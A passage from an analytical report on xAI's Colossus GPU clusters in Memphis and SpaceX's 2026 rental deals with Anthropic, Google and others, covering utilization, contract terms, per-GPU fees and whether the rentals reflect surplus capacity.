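The last figure counts only to the August call, when Grok 5 was still unfinished. If Grok 5 were released on December 31, 2026, the gap would be 438 days. xAI took at most 233 days to go from clearing land to the first working cluster at Colossus 2, so turning that cluster into a new flagship model has taken longer than building it.

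This is a rough measure of how well xAI used its hardware, because a release date also depends on data, the size of the model and how much it is refined after the main training run. Musk said that Grok 5 would include all the data SpaceX has produced in a quarter of a century, which alone could have added months. xAI also kept releasing smaller updates, including Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and Musk expected versions 4.6 and 4.7 within about a month of the August call. Still, the table shows that a faster build doesn't automatically bring the next model forward by the same amount.

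### How busy the GPUs were

A GPU assigned to a job can still spend much of its time waiting for data or for other GPUs. Engineers therefore measure utilization by comparing how much arithmetic a training run completes with the chips' theoretical peak. SpaceX's figures for installed capacity and Nvidia's figures for network throughput don't measure utilization.

The rentals give a better idea of how much xAI needed. Anthropic first agreed to rent the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and soon added some of the GB200s at Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, puts Anthropic's total at about 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic therefore got around 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, nearly all of the first cluster there.

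By Epoch AI's conversion rates, those 325,000 GPUs equal roughly 520,000 to 550,000 H100s. The two sites together had about 832,000 H100-equivalents in April, so xAI gave up almost two-thirds of its computing capacity there. It kept about as much as Colossus 1 alone had provided, and gained more when the next GPUs at Colossus 2 came online over the summer.

A lab could hardly do this in two months if it had been using every GPU for work it considered essential. xAI may have had jobs on most of the chips, but it evidently valued many of those jobs at less than the rent. It could also move training to newer hardware. Wccftech describes xAI as abandoning a "messy GPU mix" at Colossus 1, which held H100s, H200s and GB200s. When one training job uses several kinds of chip, the faster ones often sit idle until the slower ones finish. A customer with many separate jobs can run each on a single kind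 of chip and lose much less computing time.

### Anthropic's agreement

SpaceX signed a computing deal with Anthropic on 3 May 2026, according to capefearadvisors' newsletter series *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Under the filing's terms, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while its capacity grew. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, though, so neither has committed to anything close to that sum.

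Anthropic got much of the capacity quickly. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* notes that one unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. That is about $1.5 billion. The full fee for Anthropic's first eight weeks, from 3 May to the end of June, would have been about $2.4 billion, so it paid almost two-thirds of the full rate on average.

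Musk later described a shorter commitment in posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He called the Colossus 1 agreement a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce. Counted from 3 May, the 180 days ended on 30 October 2026, so the agreement can end no earlier than 28 January 2027.

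SpaceX's accounts fit Musk's version well. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter carry $14.1 billion in contracted sales, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, while the headline values of the Anthropic and Google deals add up to about $75 billion. Suppose the smaller figure covers only what the two customers must pay after 30 June, before they could first leave:

Anthropic, July 2026 to 28 January 2027: about $8.6 billion

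Google, October 2026 to March 2027: about $5.5 billion

Total: about $14.1 billion

If Anthropic could have given 90 days' notice on 30 June, its share would be only $3.7 billion and the total would be $9.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, because Google also pays a reduced fee before October and the figure may include other customers. But it suggests that SpaceX itself expects less than a fifth of the headline amount.

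### Google, Cursor and others

SpaceX announced its agreement with Google on 5 June, a week before its shares were due to start trading. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors and memory, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). The Next Web reports that Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet growing demand for Gemini Enterprise, so Google seems to want the GPUs mainly until it has more of its own.

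Google's payments under this contract depended on how fast xAI built. SpaceX had to provide the GPUs by 30 September, with a one-month grace period. If it missed that deadline, Google could cancel immediately or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee, according to terms quoted in Virginia Business. After 31 December, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk's late-September count of 550,000 working GPUs at Colossus 2 would have been more than enough to supply Google, even after subtracting Anthropic's share.

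Google pays far more per chip than Anthropic:

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Fee per month | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Fee per GPU per month | about $3,850 | about $8,360 |
| Fee per H100-equivalent per month | about $2,260–2,420 | about $3,310 |
| Fee per watt of compute power per year | about $29 | about $50 |

The last two rows assume that Google gets Blackwell GPUs. On that assumption, newer chips explain most of the difference in price per GPU, but Google still pays about 40 percent more for the same computing capacity. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that the terms had improved with each agreement. On the same call, Musk guessed that SpaceX could earn $30 to $50 per watt from Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, which is about what Google and Anthropic were already paying for the current ones.

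These rents are also two to five times Cleanview's estimate of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt for AI data centers, so delays cost more than they would at the estimated rate. At Google's rate, a month's delay to a 110,000-GPU cluster costs almost $1 billion.

Smaller customers followed. The AI startup Reflection rents capacity at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month through 2029, according to techyes' *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. At Google's price per GPU, that would pay for about 18,000 GPUs. SpaceX said in August that in the first weeks of the quarter it had signed another $6.7 billion of six-month contracts starting in October. That is about $1.1 billion a month, enough for roughly 134,000 GPUs at Google's price. SpaceX didn't name the customers on the call. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Pentagon was in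 talks by July to rent capacity to run AI models.

Cursor, the AI coding company that already shared Colossus 2 as a customer, became a SpaceX subsidiary after SpaceX agreed to buy its parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that Cursor was contributing to SpaceX's revenue by the third quarter. Cursor's use of the cluster therefore counts as SpaceX's own, and the computing it uses is no longer available for an outside customer or for Grok.

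### Adding a cluster in eight weeks

For Anthropic, renting was much faster than building. It gained the equivalent of at least 520,000 H100s in the roughly eight weeks before the full fee began, or close to 9,000 a day. Colossus 2 grew by about 3,500 H100-equivalents a day between October 2025 and June 2026. Its first cluster took more than six months to build and provided about half as much capacity as Anthropic gained.

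Anthropic could only do this because xAI had already spent that time. The agreement changed which company used the GPUs in Memphis but not how many there were, so anyone adding up the computing capacity of AI labs has to count them for Anthropic or for xAI, but not for both. The deals also make a lab's computing capacity much less stable than its buildings, because several hundred thousand GPUs could change users again on 90 days' notice.

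Renting out chips can still increase the amount of useful computing, because it uses chips that would otherwise sit idle or do less valuable work, and the rent can pay for more chips. The rent contributed little at first. In the second quarter of 2026, the new agreements brought in $1.6 billion, while SpaceX spent about $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure. Most of the money for new GPUs had to come from investors and lenders.

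By the third quarter, the segment's revenue had nearly tripled to $7.56 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). 金融界 reported that its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other items were almost $5 billion. That would cover about a quarter of the $19.6 billion that SpaceX invested across all its businesses. The company then planned to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, so its spending still far exceeded its rental income.

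### A business or a surplus?

Investors and analysts disagree about why SpaceX rents out so much of what it built. Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agreements give SpaceX a way to earn money from AI even if Grok doesn't catch up with its rivals. Demand for computing exceeds supply, and large data centers take years to build, so a company with working GPUs can charge a premium. On this view, customers are paying SpaceX for the time they save by renting a cluster that is already finished.

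The returns support this view. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of 110,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 cost about $9.1 billion, including its share of construction. Google's fee would repay that in about ten months, not counting electricity and other running costs. Johnsen's claim that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year is therefore plausible, provided customers stay that long.

Others think xAI built more than it could use. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the rented GPUs "unused computing capacity" and notes that Grok has lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in both revenue and capabilities. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) supports the claim about unused capacity, listing AI segment revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion for the first quarter, before the rentals. With so little revenue, the segment had more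 GPUs than its own customers were paying for, and renting the surplus to a competitor turned a large cost into income.

Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the rentals are a one-off or a permanent part of the company. The notice period lets SpaceX take its GPUs back when Grok needs them, but it lets customers leave when they find cheaper computing elsewhere. That could happen fairly soon. In July, Meta was reportedly discussing a similar deal with Anthropic worth up to $10 billion over two years.

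The timing suggests that both accounts are right, but for different periods. SpaceX seems to have had a surplus in May 2026, when it mostly rented out GPUs it already had, some almost two years old, and insisted on a short term in case it wanted them back. By August it was signing contracts for capacity that would only be needed from October, and planning construction around them. When an analyst asked how much of the new capacity it would have to hold back for training Grok, Musk said "maybe 10%", with far more going to inference and customers.

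Ten percent of the 1.4 GW that SpaceX had at the end of June is 140 MW, about as much power as the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 needed. But Musk was talking about the future, and he expects to have 13 GW by the end of 2027. Ten percent of that would be 1.3 GW, more than all of Colossus 2 had in September 2026. He also said in October that SpaceX would build a cluster of 440,000 Rubin GPUs for training Grok by the end of June 2027. So xAI still plans large training runs, although it now expects to use most of its computing for other things.
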